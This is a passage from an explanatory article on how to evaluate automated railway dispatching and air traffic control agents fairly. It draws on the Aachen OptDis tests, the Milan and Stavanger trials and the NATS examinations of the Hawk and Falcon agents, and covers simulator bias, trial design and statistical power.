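With equal weights, OptDis still clearly outperforms the dispatcher, so its advantage doesn't depend on the exact weights. The advantage disappears if only passenger trains are counted, with equal weights. The dispatcher reported trying to protect the faster passenger trains from further delay, often by stopping a long-distance freight train to let them pass. OptDis let the freight train go first whenever that lowered the weighted total. Part of the gap therefore reflects their different objectives.

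Delays carried over between runs also distort the percentages. Many of the trains shuttle back and forth, so a late arrival can make the next run start late. Liebhold excludes this inherited delay from the next run's increase to avoid counting it twice, but includes it in the starting delay, which makes the percentage increase smaller. In the densest timetable, the total delay of local trains rose by 54% under OptDis, from 4 hours 14 minutes to 6 hours 31 minutes, and by 84% under the dispatcher, from 1 hour 23 minutes to 2 hours 32 minutes. OptDis had the smaller percentage increase, although its local trains finished with more than twice as much delay.

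### What the dispatcher missed

The hand-made conflicts help explain why OptDis did so well in heavy traffic. In three of the four, Liebhold judged its solution and the dispatcher's equally good for punctuality. In the other, OptDis stopped a late freight train at a station to let a long-distance passenger train overtake. The dispatcher noticed the conflict too late to do this, and the passenger train lost four minutes.

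The dispatcher reported the same difficulty throughout the busier cases, and also reported neglecting a single-track line while dealing with high-speed trains elsewhere. This suggests that much of OptDis's advantage came from watching every train at once, and less from finding better solutions to the conflicts that both saw. A second dispatcher or a more insistent warning might have narrowed the gap, and the laboratory could test both.

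Because the experiment had only one dispatcher, it can't show how OptDis compares with dispatchers in general. This person may have been unusually good or bad at the task, and another hundred test cases would only measure the same person more precisely. Testing ten dispatchers on two cases each would give a better estimate of how dispatchers perform in general than testing one dispatcher on 20, although it would measure each individual less precisely.

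The controls could also have affected the result. OptDis sent its decisions straight to the trains, whereas the dispatcher had to drag blocks across a diagram or type in new times, and then confirm the change. Someone used to other controls might be slower with these. The interface also limited the dispatcher to the measures available to OptDis, which did not include cancelling a train or turning it back before its destination. Liebhold considers such measures crucial in some situations. An experienced dispatcher may know when to use them, but the experiment did not test this.

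### When the simulator shares the optimiser's assumptions

An optimiser plans train movements using estimates of how long each one will take. If the simulator uses the same estimates, every simulated run will match the plan, even if real trains would behave differently.

Suppose the optimiser allows 60 seconds for a freight train to clear a junction, so it sends the train ahead of an express due 80 seconds later. In reality, this type of freight train takes 90 seconds, so the express has to brake and loses two minutes. A dispatcher who knows how slowly these trains pull away holds the freight train back, delaying it by one minute. A simulator that also uses 60 seconds will record no delay for the optimiser and one minute for the dispatcher, even though the dispatcher's decision causes less delay on the real railway.

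The Aachen laboratory had this weakness despite its physical trains. OptDis is part of a planning package called LUKS, and Liebhold exported the acceleration tables from LUKS to the software that drove the trains, so that both would calculate the same running times. This made the system work smoothly, but it also meant that OptDis's predictions were probably more accurate than on a real railway, where drivers and weather vary. The dispatcher saw the same predictions on the screen, but their experience of how trains deviate from predictions was less useful than usual.

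A separate simulator reduces the problem, especially if it adds random errors, as the one in the earlier Utrecht study did. The evaluator should also test consistent errors, for example by making every freight train 10% slower than the optimiser assumes. Random errors partly cancel out over many trains, but a consistent error affects every plan that relies on the wrong assumption.

### Choosing the scenarios

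Researchers often select difficult problems. For DISPLIB, Kloster and colleagues kept only the harder Norwegian cases, and some of the problems from Siemens contain a few trains chosen for their particularly challenging interactions. Easy problems would be useless for ranking programs, since every program would solve them.

Testing only difficult situations also exaggerates the benefit to a railway. Suppose 5% of situations are difficult, and a program saves four minutes in each of those but nothing in the rest. The test will show an average saving of four minutes, while the railway will save an average of 12 seconds per situation.

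The choice of test problems can also favour one method over another. Knutsen and colleagues used only problems that best-first search, a standard search method, could solve in 500 to 10,000 steps. Best-first search looked excellent as the number of steps approached 10,000, because the researchers had left out every problem it could not solve within that limit. They point this out and warn against extrapolating from the result. Their selection helped a rival of the method they were proposing, but a supplier could just as easily discard the cases that its own product handles badly.

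To estimate the benefit on an ordinary day, the evaluator should draw situations at random from several months of records. Random sampling will include few serious disruptions, so it makes sense to add more of them and then reduce their weight in the average to match how often they occur. Someone other than the supplier should choose the situations, and the supplier shouldn't see them before the test. Otherwise its engineers may tune the program to those situations, perhaps without meaning to.

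### Trains that always obey

In the Aachen laboratory, trains followed every instruction exactly. Liebhold notes that if a dispatching system specified 61 km/h, a real driver might run at 60, because speed restrictions normally come in multiples of five. This matters particularly for OptDis, which tended to resolve conflicts by slowing trains well before they met. The dispatcher more often added a stop at a station, which requires less precision from the driver.

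Small departures from an instruction may be harmless, but drivers also ignore instructions altogether. In the headway trial mentioned earlier, they complied on only 35% of occasions. Suppose a plan saves six minutes if the driver complies and costs two if not. With full compliance it saves six minutes, but with 35% compliance the average saving is

0.35 × 6 − 0.65 × 2 = 0.8 minutes.

The plan does more harm than good when compliance is below 25%. An evaluator can repeat the simulation at different compliance rates to find out how much of the advantage remains.

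Simulated passengers also usually board without delaying the train. Liebhold set a minimum stop of 30 seconds for all passenger trains. At a real station, more people may be waiting for a late train, so it may take longer to load and become later still. A simulator with fixed stopping times will underestimate the harm of delaying a crowded train. OptDis's model also leaves out passengers' connections, so the laboratory tests could not count broken connections against OptDis.

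### Checking a simulator against real traffic

An evaluator can check a simulator by having it reproduce past days. The simulator starts from the recorded train positions and receives the original breakdowns and late arrivals, along with the dispatcher's actual decisions. The times it produces for each station and junction should then roughly match the records. The days must be different from those the developers used to adjust the simulator, because it can match those days well and still fail on others.

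The evaluator should calculate the errors separately for 10, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, since they tend to grow with time. Corman and colleagues warn that simulated traffic always differs somewhat from actual traffic, and that the difference increases with the time between measuring the trains' positions and carrying out a decision. This interval includes the time the dispatcher needs to consider the program's proposal. A fair test should include the whole interval, because if the simulated trains stand still while the program calculates and the dispatcher thinks, both get time they wouldn't have in actual operation.

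A simulator can match real arrival times on average and still give the wrong ranking of two plans. If simulated trains of every type arrive 30 seconds early, the error affects both plans and may largely cancel out, but if only freight trains arrive early, plans that send freight first will look better than they are. The evaluator therefore needs to see the errors separately for each type of train and for busy and quiet periods.

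A more direct check uses conflicts that come up again and again. Suppose the records contain 200 occasions on which a freight train and an express reached the same junction together, and dispatchers sent the freight train first on 80 of them. The evaluator can compare the average delay after each choice with the simulator's prediction for the same occasions. Dispatchers don't choose at random, so the freight trains they sent first may have been faster or the expresses later than usual, and the comparison should match occasions that were similar in these respects. (Researchers in air traffic control have built a digital twin, a simulation designed to match real airspace, that makes realistic tests possible there.)

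The smaller the advantage a simulator is meant to detect, the more accurate it has to be. At Utrecht, ROMA's total delay was 4.7 seconds lower than that of first come, first served. A ten-second underestimate of the time one common type of train needs to clear a junction could be enough to create or hide that difference. The Aachen results in heavy traffic leave much more room for error, at least when measured by OptDis's own weights.

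## Trials in live operation

A trial on a working railway involves real drivers, passengers and faults, so its results do not depend on how accurately a simulator represents them. However, the railway can carry out only one decision in each situation. If a dispatcher holds a freight train for an express, the evaluator can measure the delay that follows, but cannot observe what would have happened if the freight train had gone first.

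No design can recover the missing result of a single decision. A trial can only compare averages over many decisions or periods, and the answer depends on who controlled which ones. Take a line with as many busy hours as quiet ones, where automation would save five minutes of delay in every hour:

| | Delay with dispatcher | Delay with automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busy hour | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
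| Quiet hour | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

If automation averages 15 minutes in quiet hours and 55 in busy ones, and dispatchers average 20 and 60, automation saves five minutes in both. But if a cautious manager allows automation only in quiet hours and leaves the busy hours to dispatchers, it will appear to save 45 minutes. If the manager uses it only in busy hours, it will appear to add 35 minutes. When both get an equal share of busy and quiet hours, the averages are 35 and 40, which gives the true difference of five minutes.

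### Shadow mode

The safest design is shadow mode, which gives the automation no control. The program receives live data and logs the decisions it would make while a dispatcher runs the trains. This can expose problems that old data would hide, such as late position reports or a closed track missing from the database. It also shows whether the program decides in time and, if the dispatcher can't see its choices, how often it disagrees with the dispatcher.

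Shadow mode can't show how the program's decisions would have turned out. Suppose the program would hold a freight train at a station, but the dispatcher sends it on. When the program recalculates a minute later, the train is already on the single track ahead. Every new plan starts from a situation the dispatcher created, so the program never has to plan around the consequences of its own decisions. If one of those decisions would have caused a deadlock, the dispatcher has already prevented it by acting differently.

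The program's predictions are a poor substitute for results. Suppose it predicts 20 minutes of delay for its own plan and 22 minutes for the dispatcher's, but the actual delay under the dispatcher's plan is 35 minutes. Of the program's apparent 15-minute advantage, 13 minutes came from events that neither plan accounted for.

Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, ran a similar test in several operating centres in 2011 and 2012. According to Liebhold, the railway's infrastructure company compared a program's recommendations with experienced dispatchers' solutions under real-time conditions. The program applied fixed rules to pairs of conflicting trains. The dispatchers' feedback helped the developers improve it, but the railway did not adopt it for long-term use in dispatching. The program's algorithms now help give trains energy-saving speed advice.

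### Before and after

The simplest way to measure results is to compare delays before and after a railway installs the system. But the timetable, the weather and the number of passengers may all have changed too, and any of these could affect delays more than the system does.

The choice of line can also make a system look effective when it isn't. Suppose ten lines each average 100 hours of delay a year, with a standard deviation of 10 hours from year to year. In any one year, the worst of them will have about 115 hours by chance alone. If the railway installs the system on that line, delay will probably fall by about 13% the next year even if the system has no effect.

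A second line without the system makes the comparison more convincing. If delay falls from 100 hours to 85 on the line with the system, and from 100 to 92 on a similar line without it, the evaluator can attribute about 7 hours of the reduction to the system. This assumes that delay on the two lines would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to check. The evidence is stronger if the delay returns when the railway switches the system off. A trial can plan for this by alternating between the system and the operators.

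### Sixteen hours in Milan

The Milan trial used matched periods. ATM, the city's transport company, wanted computers to control trains at its metro terminals, where each train arrives, unloads, reverses and leaves. Bombardier built the system, and researchers at the University of Rome developed the algorithm that chose each train's path through the station and its departure time.

Mannino (2011), in *Real-Time Traffic Control in Railway Systems*, reports that peak trains at Sesto, the metro's main terminal, ran 90 seconds apart, and that the station could never make up even a few seconds of extra delay. The system had at most five seconds to read the trains' positions, compute a plan and signal the next moves, which left less than one second for the optimisation.

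ATM tested the system against the dispatchers at one of the terminals before putting it into service. Its engineers identified eight pairs of one-hour slots with equivalent traffic patterns. In each pair, the system controlled one slot and the dispatchers the other. The 8% average gain in punctuality and in even spacing mentioned earlier comes from these sixteen hours. Lamorgese and colleagues, who report the gain, do not explain how the engineers decided which slot went to the system.

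Mannino's earlier account differs slightly, giving an improvement of more than 8% on one cumulative measure that the developers had agreed with ATM's engineers. A combined score can rise while one of its parts gets worse. If the trains became much more evenly spaced but slightly less punctual, a railway whose only goal was punctuality would have done better to keep its dispatchers.

The trial's measures also suited the system, whose objective function penalised much the same things: early, late or unevenly spaced departures. The function depended only on departure times. If the trial's measures did too, neither would penalise holding a full train outside the station as long as it later departed on time, whereas a dispatcher might have let the passengers off sooner.

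Some of the gain may have come from sending commands faster. Mannino describes dispatchers in peak hours watching several screens, talking to colleagues and calling drivers by radio. A system that sends each routine command promptly could beat them without making better choices about which train goes first. ATM could have tested this by giving some slots to a simple machine that set routes in a fixed sequence.

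The people who reported the result had an interest in it. Mannino helped develop the algorithm and is an author of every account of the trial mentioned here. His co-author on the main technical paper, Mannino and Mascis (2009), *Optimal Real-Time Traffic Control in Metro Stations*, worked for Bombardier. Under the contract, ATM would accept the system only if the comparison was favourable. But ATM, as the buyer, had good reason not to pay for a system that performed worse than its own staff, and its engineers chose the slots and agreed the measure.

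The system went into service in July 2007. Borndörfer, Klug and colleagues (2015) report in *Recent Success Stories on Optimization of Railway Systems* that its use ended in 2009, when Bombardier lost the tender to renew the metro's signalling. Its removal is therefore not evidence that its decisions were poor. Liebhold, however, lists the system as still in use.

### What eight pairs can show

An average improvement of 8% over eight pairs could mean that the system was about 8% better in every pair, or that it was no better in seven and 64% better in the eighth, perhaps because a door jammed during the dispatchers' hour. The second possibility is unlikely, because Mannino writes that the system outperformed the dispatchers "in most cases".

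A sign test uses only the number of pairs that each side won. If the system and the dispatchers were equally good, each pair would be like the toss of a coin. The probability that one side would win all eight is

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008.

The factor of 2 is there because either side could have won them all. For less one-sided results, the calculation adds up every outcome at least as extreme:

| Pairs won by the system | Two-sided probability if both were equally good |
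| --- | --- |
| 8 of 8 | 0.008 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.29 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.73 |

If Mannino's "cases" are the eight pairs, the dispatchers did at least as well as the system in one or more of them. Even if the system did better in seven, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level on this test.

The sign test ignores the size of each gain, so a test that uses the sizes might give a clearer result, depending on how much the differences varied between pairs. An average gain of 8% over eight pairs would be significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation were below about 9.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 16 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 21%.

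An evaluator can work out beforehand how many pairs a trial needs. Let g be the gain that the trial should be able to detect and s the standard deviation of the differences between paired periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)² pairs.

For a gain of 8% and a standard deviation of 16%, this gives 7.84 × 4, or about 32 pairs. Halving the gain multiplies the number by four:

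| Standard deviation of paired differences | Pairs needed for an 8% gain | Pairs needed for a 4% gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 8 | 32 |
| 16% | 32 | 126 |
| 24% | 71 | 283 |

(The formula is an approximation, and small trials need two or three more pairs than it gives.)

With a standard deviation of 16%, a trial of eight pairs would detect a real gain of 8% only about one time in four. Any trial that did detect it would overstate it, because the measured average would have to exceed about 13% to be statistically significant.

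Good matching reduces the number of periods needed. If delay varies between individual hours with a standard deviation of 20%, a trial with unmatched hours needs about 98 hours on each side. If matching reduces the standard deviation of the differences between matched hours to 16%, the trial needs 32 on each side.

Counting trains instead of hours would make the Milan trial seem much larger than it was. At one train every 90 seconds, 320 trains run in eight hours, but they can't count as 320 separate tests because a late departure also delays the trains behind it.

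### Assigning periods by chance

The sign test assumes that the system and the human operators had an equal chance of getting the easier hour in every pair. This may not hold if people choose who gets which hour, because two hours with the same timetable can still differ. For example, the later hour may have more crowded platforms, and the system may always have had the earlier one.

Random assignment makes the assumption true. The evaluator tosses a coin for each pair, preferably just before its first period, so nobody can prepare for one side's turn. With eight pairs there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments, all equally likely. If the system and the dispatchers would have produced the same delay as each other in any given hour, and one hour in each pair was easier, only one of the 256 assignments would give the system all eight easier hours.

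Assigning hours by chance can still leave a small trial unbalanced. In about 29% of trials with eight pairs of hours, one side will get the harder hour in at least six pairs. Matching is therefore still useful, because it reduces the difference between the hours in each pair.

Each period has to count toward the side it was assigned to, even if the other side takes over partway through. If a train breaks down 20 minutes into the system's hour and the dispatcher takes over, dropping that hour or crediting it to the dispatcher would leave the system's most difficult traffic out of its results. In Milan, dispatchers could reroute trains, edit the timetable and close tracks when a train failed, and the program would recalculate to account for these changes. The system's result in such an hour therefore depends partly on the dispatcher.

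Even a large randomised trial shows only the average effect on one line under the traffic during the trial, and it does not show which decisions produced the gain. A few dozen ordinary hours are unlikely to include a closed station or a major signal failure, and they reveal almost nothing about accidents because accidents are far too rare.

### Delay that leaves the trial

Delays carry over from one period to the next. If the dispatchers end their hour with trains running late, the system starts with those trains, and some of the delay from the dispatchers' hour counts against it.

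Suppose dispatchers cause 40 minutes of delay an hour and the system causes 32, and a quarter of each hour's total delay carries over into the next. If either were in control permanently, the hourly total would settle at 53.3 minutes for the dispatchers and 42.7 for the system, a difference of 10.7. If they alternate every hour, each inherits delay from the other:

Dispatchers: 40 + 0.25 × 44.8 = 51.2 minutes

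System: 32 + 0.25 × 51.2 = 44.8 minutes

The trial shows a difference of only 6.4 minutes, 40% less than the railway would gain by switching permanently. Tossing a coin stops one side from always following the other, but some of each side's delay is still counted in the other's total. If each side controls two hours at a time and the evaluator counts only the second hour, the measured difference rises to 9.4 minutes, but each comparison then takes four hours instead of two.

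Delay can also spread into the neighbouring area, where the dispatcher cannot prevent it from arriving. If a system saves 30 minutes in its own area but adds 40 in the next, a trial that measures only the first area will record a success. To avoid this, the evaluator can measure delay at each train's final destination or include the neighbouring areas in the total.

### Working under observation

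Dispatchers may work harder when they know someone is comparing them with a machine. For example, they might normally have 100 minutes of delay in a busy hour but reduce it to 94 during the trial. A system that has 92 minutes of delay will then seem only 2% better, although it would reduce delay by 8% in a busy hour outside the trial.

In Milan, the comparison decided whether the system would enter service, so dispatchers who didn't want it had a reason to work harder than usual. If they did, the 8% understates ATM's gain on an ordinary day. A trial could also overstate the gain if the supplier's engineers stand by during the system's hours and fix problems that would normally wait until morning.

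An evaluator can check whether dispatchers are making an extra effort during the trial by comparing their performance with records from the same hours in the weeks before. A longer trial also helps, since few people can keep up an unusual effort for months.

### Accepted and rejected advice

Railway dispatchers don't accept or reject an advisory system's suggestions at random. A railway can compare the delays that follow accepted and rejected suggestions without arranging a trial, but the comparison will therefore be badly biased.

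Suppose the advice has no effect on delay. Of 1,000 situations, 900 are easy and lead to one minute of delay each, and 100 are hard and lead to ten minutes each. Dispatchers accept 95% of suggestions in easy situations and 40% in hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 855 | 40 | 1.4 minutes |
| Rejected | 45 | 60 | 6.1 minutes |

Accepting the advice seems to save almost five minutes each time, but it actually saves nothing. Comparing accepted with rejected advice is even more misleading when operators accept most of it. Borndörfer and colleagues report that dispatchers followed their systems' suggestions 94% of the time on average. The remaining 6% are probably unusual situations, so they are a poor baseline for judging the rest.

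A fairer method is to decide at random whether the dispatcher sees the advice. The evaluator then compares all the situations where the dispatcher saw it with all those where they didn't, whatever the dispatcher chose to do. This measures what the railway would gain by providing the advice, given that dispatchers would ignore some of it.

Such trials need a lot of data, because most of the advice matches what the dispatcher would have done without it. If the advice changes the decision in 5% of situations and saves four minutes each time, the average saving across all situations is 0.2 minutes. With a standard deviation of five minutes, the trial needs about 9,800 situations with the advice and as many without.

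The evaluator can reduce this by counting only situations in which the program wants to depart from the timetable order. The program has to keep running while its advice is hidden, so that the evaluator can identify these situations in both groups. If they make up 10% of the total and include every decision that the advice would change, the average saving among them is two minutes. The trial then needs only about 98 of them in each group, from about 980 situations per group. Because one decision affects the next, the trial would need more in practice, and it is better to show or hide the advice for a whole shift than to switch between showing and hiding it from one conflict to the next.

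### Forty thousand solutions at Stavanger

Between February and October 2014, dispatchers at Stavanger in Norway tested an advisory program on the railway line to Moi. The line is 123 km long, has 16 stations and carries around 100 trains every 12 hours on weekdays. Whenever the situation changed, the program computed a new schedule and showed it as a graph of train movements. Dispatchers could follow or ignore the schedule. The program solved about 40,000 scheduling problems during the test and typically found the best schedule in two to four seconds.

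The test showed that the program could keep up with live traffic for months. This was a technical achievement because, as Lamorgese and colleagues explain, standard software often fails to find even a workable schedule for such problems in the time available.

The program's solutions were "best" only by its own objective function, so the trial did not show that it made better decisions than the dispatchers. At roughly 150 a day, many of the 40,000 solutions would also have dealt with the same trains as a solution from a few minutes earlier, so they do not count as 40,000 separate tests.

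Borndörfer and colleagues report that dispatchers and managers received the system well. They quote the head of operations at NSB, the main passenger operator, who expected it to improve punctuality, but they give no measured improvement. In late 2014 the railway suspended the system for legal reasons, so that the institute that owned the optimisation software could bid for a national signalling contract.

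The eight-month test was long enough to have measured the effect on punctuality. The dispatching centre could have paired similar days, then shown the program's schedule on one randomly chosen day in each pair and hidden it on the other. This would have provided more than 100 pairs, over three times the 32 needed in the earlier example, though advice that dispatchers can ignore may have a smaller effect than direct control and so require more pairs.

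### Deployment without a comparison

Other railways have put optimisation systems into service on similar evidence. Foglietta, Leo and colleagues describe one that began work at one of Rome's largest stations in February 2014, in *An optimized, automatic TMS in operations in Roma Tiburtina and Monfalcone stations*. They report that its two algorithms find good or optimal solutions in less than a second. Borndörfer and colleagues add that the faster algorithm comes within 0.6% of the optimum on average. But this figure compares the algorithm with the best schedule in its own model, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm outperforms the station's dispatchers.

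Trials in Germany have relied heavily on feedback from dispatchers. Liebhold reports that dispatchers in the Berlin S-Bahn pilot of ADA-PMB considered its recommendations reasonable and applicable, and that the infrastructure company intended to keep using the program. Like a high acceptance rate, such feedback suggests that the recommendations are workable, but not that they are better than the dispatchers' own plans. A second pilot began in November 2022 in Frankfurt, where high-speed, regional and freight trains share the tracks. The developers first had to extend the program to handle overtaking, which was unnecessary in Berlin because all S-Bahn trains run at the same speeds.

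Germany's new national dispatching system, LeiDis-D, came into use in 2022. Its developers built it on software from SBB, the Swiss national railway, which had used its own version since 2009. During the first phase, the German railway ran LeiDis-D alongside the older systems to check that it was stable and that its data were good. These checks do not measure the quality of dispatching.

The largest deployment is at Union Pacific, an American freight railway with about 1,000 trains running at any time. *Solving train scheduling problems* (Mannino, 2025) states that an automatic dispatching system went into use in all 12 of the railway's regions in autumn 2021. This developer's claim does not establish how much delay the system saves or whether dispatchers would do better.

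A railway with several regions can run a trial at little extra cost by introducing the system one region at a time, in random order. If one of 12 regions starts each month, there will be 11 months in which some regions have the system and others don't. The evaluator can compare the two groups within each month, when the season is the same and demand is similar. Late trains pass between neighbouring regions, so the comparison should track delays across regional boundaries.

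## Examination by expert instructors

Air traffic control has no equivalent of railway interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, so a controller's decision is good only if it keeps the aircraft safe even when something goes wrong. Simple measures such as delay are a poor way to assess this.

Colleges that train controllers examine candidates by having an instructor watch them handle prepared traffic and grade their work. A program can take the same examination, and controllers will already know what the grades mean.

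Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two programs in this way. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control.

### The course and the exam

New NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course. They attend classes and complete about 30 simulator exercises, in which they control a fictional sector (the block of airspace that one controller manages) and speak by radio to someone who plays the pilots. They must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

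Instructors grade trainees on six competencies: safety, planning, controlling, coordination, communication with pilots, and "human factors", such as how trainees cope with their own mistakes. Controlling means giving effective instructions. Coordination means making agreements with neighbouring sectors and delivering aircraft at the agreed place and height.

The course follows British regulations, and 39 of its objectives need a practical test. In 15 workshops, the researchers worked with controllers and instructors to decide which parts to test programs on. They kept safety, controlling, planning and part of coordination, but left out communication and human factors. The programs send instructions as data, and they don't negotiate with neighbouring sectors because the exercise fixes the handover conditions in advance. The simulator also updates the flight strips, the records a controller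 keeps for each aircraft. Trainees have to communicate, negotiate and update the strips while controlling traffic, so a program that gets the same grade as a trainee has done an easier job.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. In the exam, the program controls three 30-minute exercises, watched by an instructor who knows which parts of the job to ignore. After each run, the instructor writes a report and grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

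A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a candidate will rarely fail for one small error but may fail for repeating it.

### Checking the simulator

The exam runs in the project's digital twin of British airspace, which can also replay recorded traffic. For the exam, the twin imitates the college's simulator. Instructors built each exercise around particular conflicts between aircraft, so an aircraft that climbs a little faster in the twin than in the simulator could remove a conflict or create a new one.

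To check for this, the researchers gave the twin the instructions from 46 recorded trainee runs of the three exam exercises and compared the resulting aircraft positions with the recorded ones. Average errors in the three exercises were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested a tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, half the required separation. In the worst exercise, about 8% of aircraft exceeded it, and the researchers checked each by hand for any significant effect on the exercise.

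This compares one simulator with another, so it provides little evidence about real aircraft. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence required before anyone can rely on the twin for its intended uses, and they don't yet claim to have all of it. Aerospace America reported that the partners also planned a 2026 experiment in which a program would receive real-time information about live traffic.

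### Checking the instructors

An exam is of little use if the grade depends on who is grading. Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent assessors agree when scoring the same performance. To measure it, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by programs, and had at least seven college instructors grade each one independently.

The researchers report two measures of agreement. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if they rank them identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The average over pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.64. When m instructors all rank the same runs without ties, the two are linked:

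mean rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

With seven instructors, a Kendall's W of 0.64 is equivalent to an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.58, so the two figures express the same result. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the grades at random, which rules out chance as the explanation.

A correlation of 0.59 still leaves plenty of room for individual opinion. If each grade combines a judgement that all instructors share with an independent personal element, the personal element accounts for roughly 41% of the variation. Averaging the grades of k instructors raises the reliability to about

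0.59k / (1 + 0.59(k − 1)),

which is 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven. Because the twin can replay a run, NATS could have two more instructors grade it later at little cost.

Instructors graded programs about as consistently as they graded trainees. This matters because a program could have behaved so strangely that instructors had no common basis for judging it.

### Hawk and Falcon

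The two programs, which the project calls agents, work very differently. One of them, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing practice runs with instructors and studying the training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising height.

Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, then repeatedly varies the plans in search of efficient ones that meet the safety requirements and the agreed exit conditions.

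Both failed in January 2025. The developers revised Hawk, and it took the exam again in August. In the table, a pass means the assessor rated the competency satisfactory.

| Exam | Safety | Planning | Controlling | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

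Falcon passed coordination because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement of every plan. Hawk did not guarantee them, and in January the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed Hawk's rules to give exit heights more priority and to move aircraft into position earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the right height.

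The written reports are an advantage of the method because a total score could not have guided these repairs. They also create a problem for the second exam. Carvell and colleagues mention only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones twice. Some of its improvement may then come from fixing faults that the first exam revealed in those exercises. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how far the improvement carries over.

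The January results may also understate what one of the programs could do. In an interview for *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, an international association of air traffic control providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one program planned so that it could keep up in real time. He attributes its failure to processing power rather than its method, but doesn't name the program. This distinction would matter to a railway deciding whether to keep developing a program, but less to one deciding whether to use it now, because a controller can't wait for a slow plan.

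Trainees take this exam early in their training, long before they hold a licence, so a program that passed would have met only the minimum standard for a beginner on part of the job. We still wouldn't know how it compared with a working controller. To compare them, NATS could ask some licensed controllers to do the exam exercises and have instructors grade their runs alongside the programs'.

### Why a run without incident can fail

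Falcon's assessor noted "no losses of separation in any of the exercises", meaning that no two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Hawk's assessor found none either. Both programs still failed on safety, because the college teaches trainees to ensure separation as well as maintain it. Ensuring it means giving instructions that leave the aircraft safe even if the pilot responds late, the wind changes or the controller can't give another instruction.

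For example, an aircraft that is 5,000 feet above another may have to descend through its level. If the two will be within 5 nautical miles of each other in four minutes, the first must be at least 1,000 feet below the second by then. If it descends at the expected 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 3,000 feet below.

However, descent rates are hard to predict. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the paper's model mispredicted the rate by 566 feet per minute on average, and the standard industry model by 1,009. If the aircraft in the example descends 566 feet per minute more slowly than expected throughout, it will be only 736 feet below the other, which is too close.

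A controller who wants to ensure separation can instead tell the pilot to stop the descent 1,000 feet above the other aircraft, then continue down once the two have passed. This takes a second instruction and probably some extra fuel. But if the pilot is slow to start down or the radio fails, the aircraft stays above the other one.

A riskier instruction usually works. Hawk's assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. If each of the six had a 2% chance of ending in a loss of separation, 89% of such exams would end without one, and an evaluator who counted only losses would usually give the program a perfect score. A program that kept controlling traffic this way would still lose separation about once every 12.5 hours.

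The exam relies on the instructor to notice these risks because few of them arise in the exercises. The twin has a model, based on past flights, that varies how aircraft climb and descend, but Carvell and colleagues leave designing exercises around it to future work.

### Unfamiliar solutions

In the January runs, Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling. Carvell and colleagues say this is partly because Hawk's rules draw on experts' advice, so instructors recognise its technique, whereas Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers expect standard patterns and tidy headings, and optimisers' paths can look erratic to them even when the paths meet every formal requirement.

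Some of this penalty could be for solutions that are unfamiliar but harmless. Suppose the college teaches controllers to turn one aircraft 20 degrees to pass behind another, while an optimiser turns both by 10 degrees. If the optimiser's solution keeps the aircraft just as far apart, leaves the same margin for error and adds less distance, it is better. An instructor who marks it down for looking odd is grading how closely it follows the course. If developers then revise the program to please instructors, they will remove its improvements along with its faults. Controllers have also rejected their own solutions when these were labelled as machine-generated, so an instructor's discomfort is weak evidence of danger.

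Orderly methods do have advantages, though. If the program fails, a controller has to take over within moments, and will understand a familiar pattern sooner. Aircraft on predictable paths also need less watching, because a deviation stands out.

Limited radio time is another reason for instructors to judge technique. A controller can speak to only one pilot at a time, and each pilot has to repeat the instruction back. Kent and colleagues note that programs trained by trial and error often issue a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed, which would overload pilots. The exam barely tests for this, because communication is out of scope and a program can send several instructions at once in the twin. The instructor's view of its technique may be the only thing that counts against a program that issues too many instructions.

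But familiar technique can be unsafe too. Kent and colleagues point out that rule-based programs tend to treat a standard manoeuvre as safe in a standard situation, although solving one conflict may create a worse one a few minutes later. In August, Hawk's technique earned a satisfactory grade in controlling, but Hawk still failed on safety.

### Agreement and shared bias

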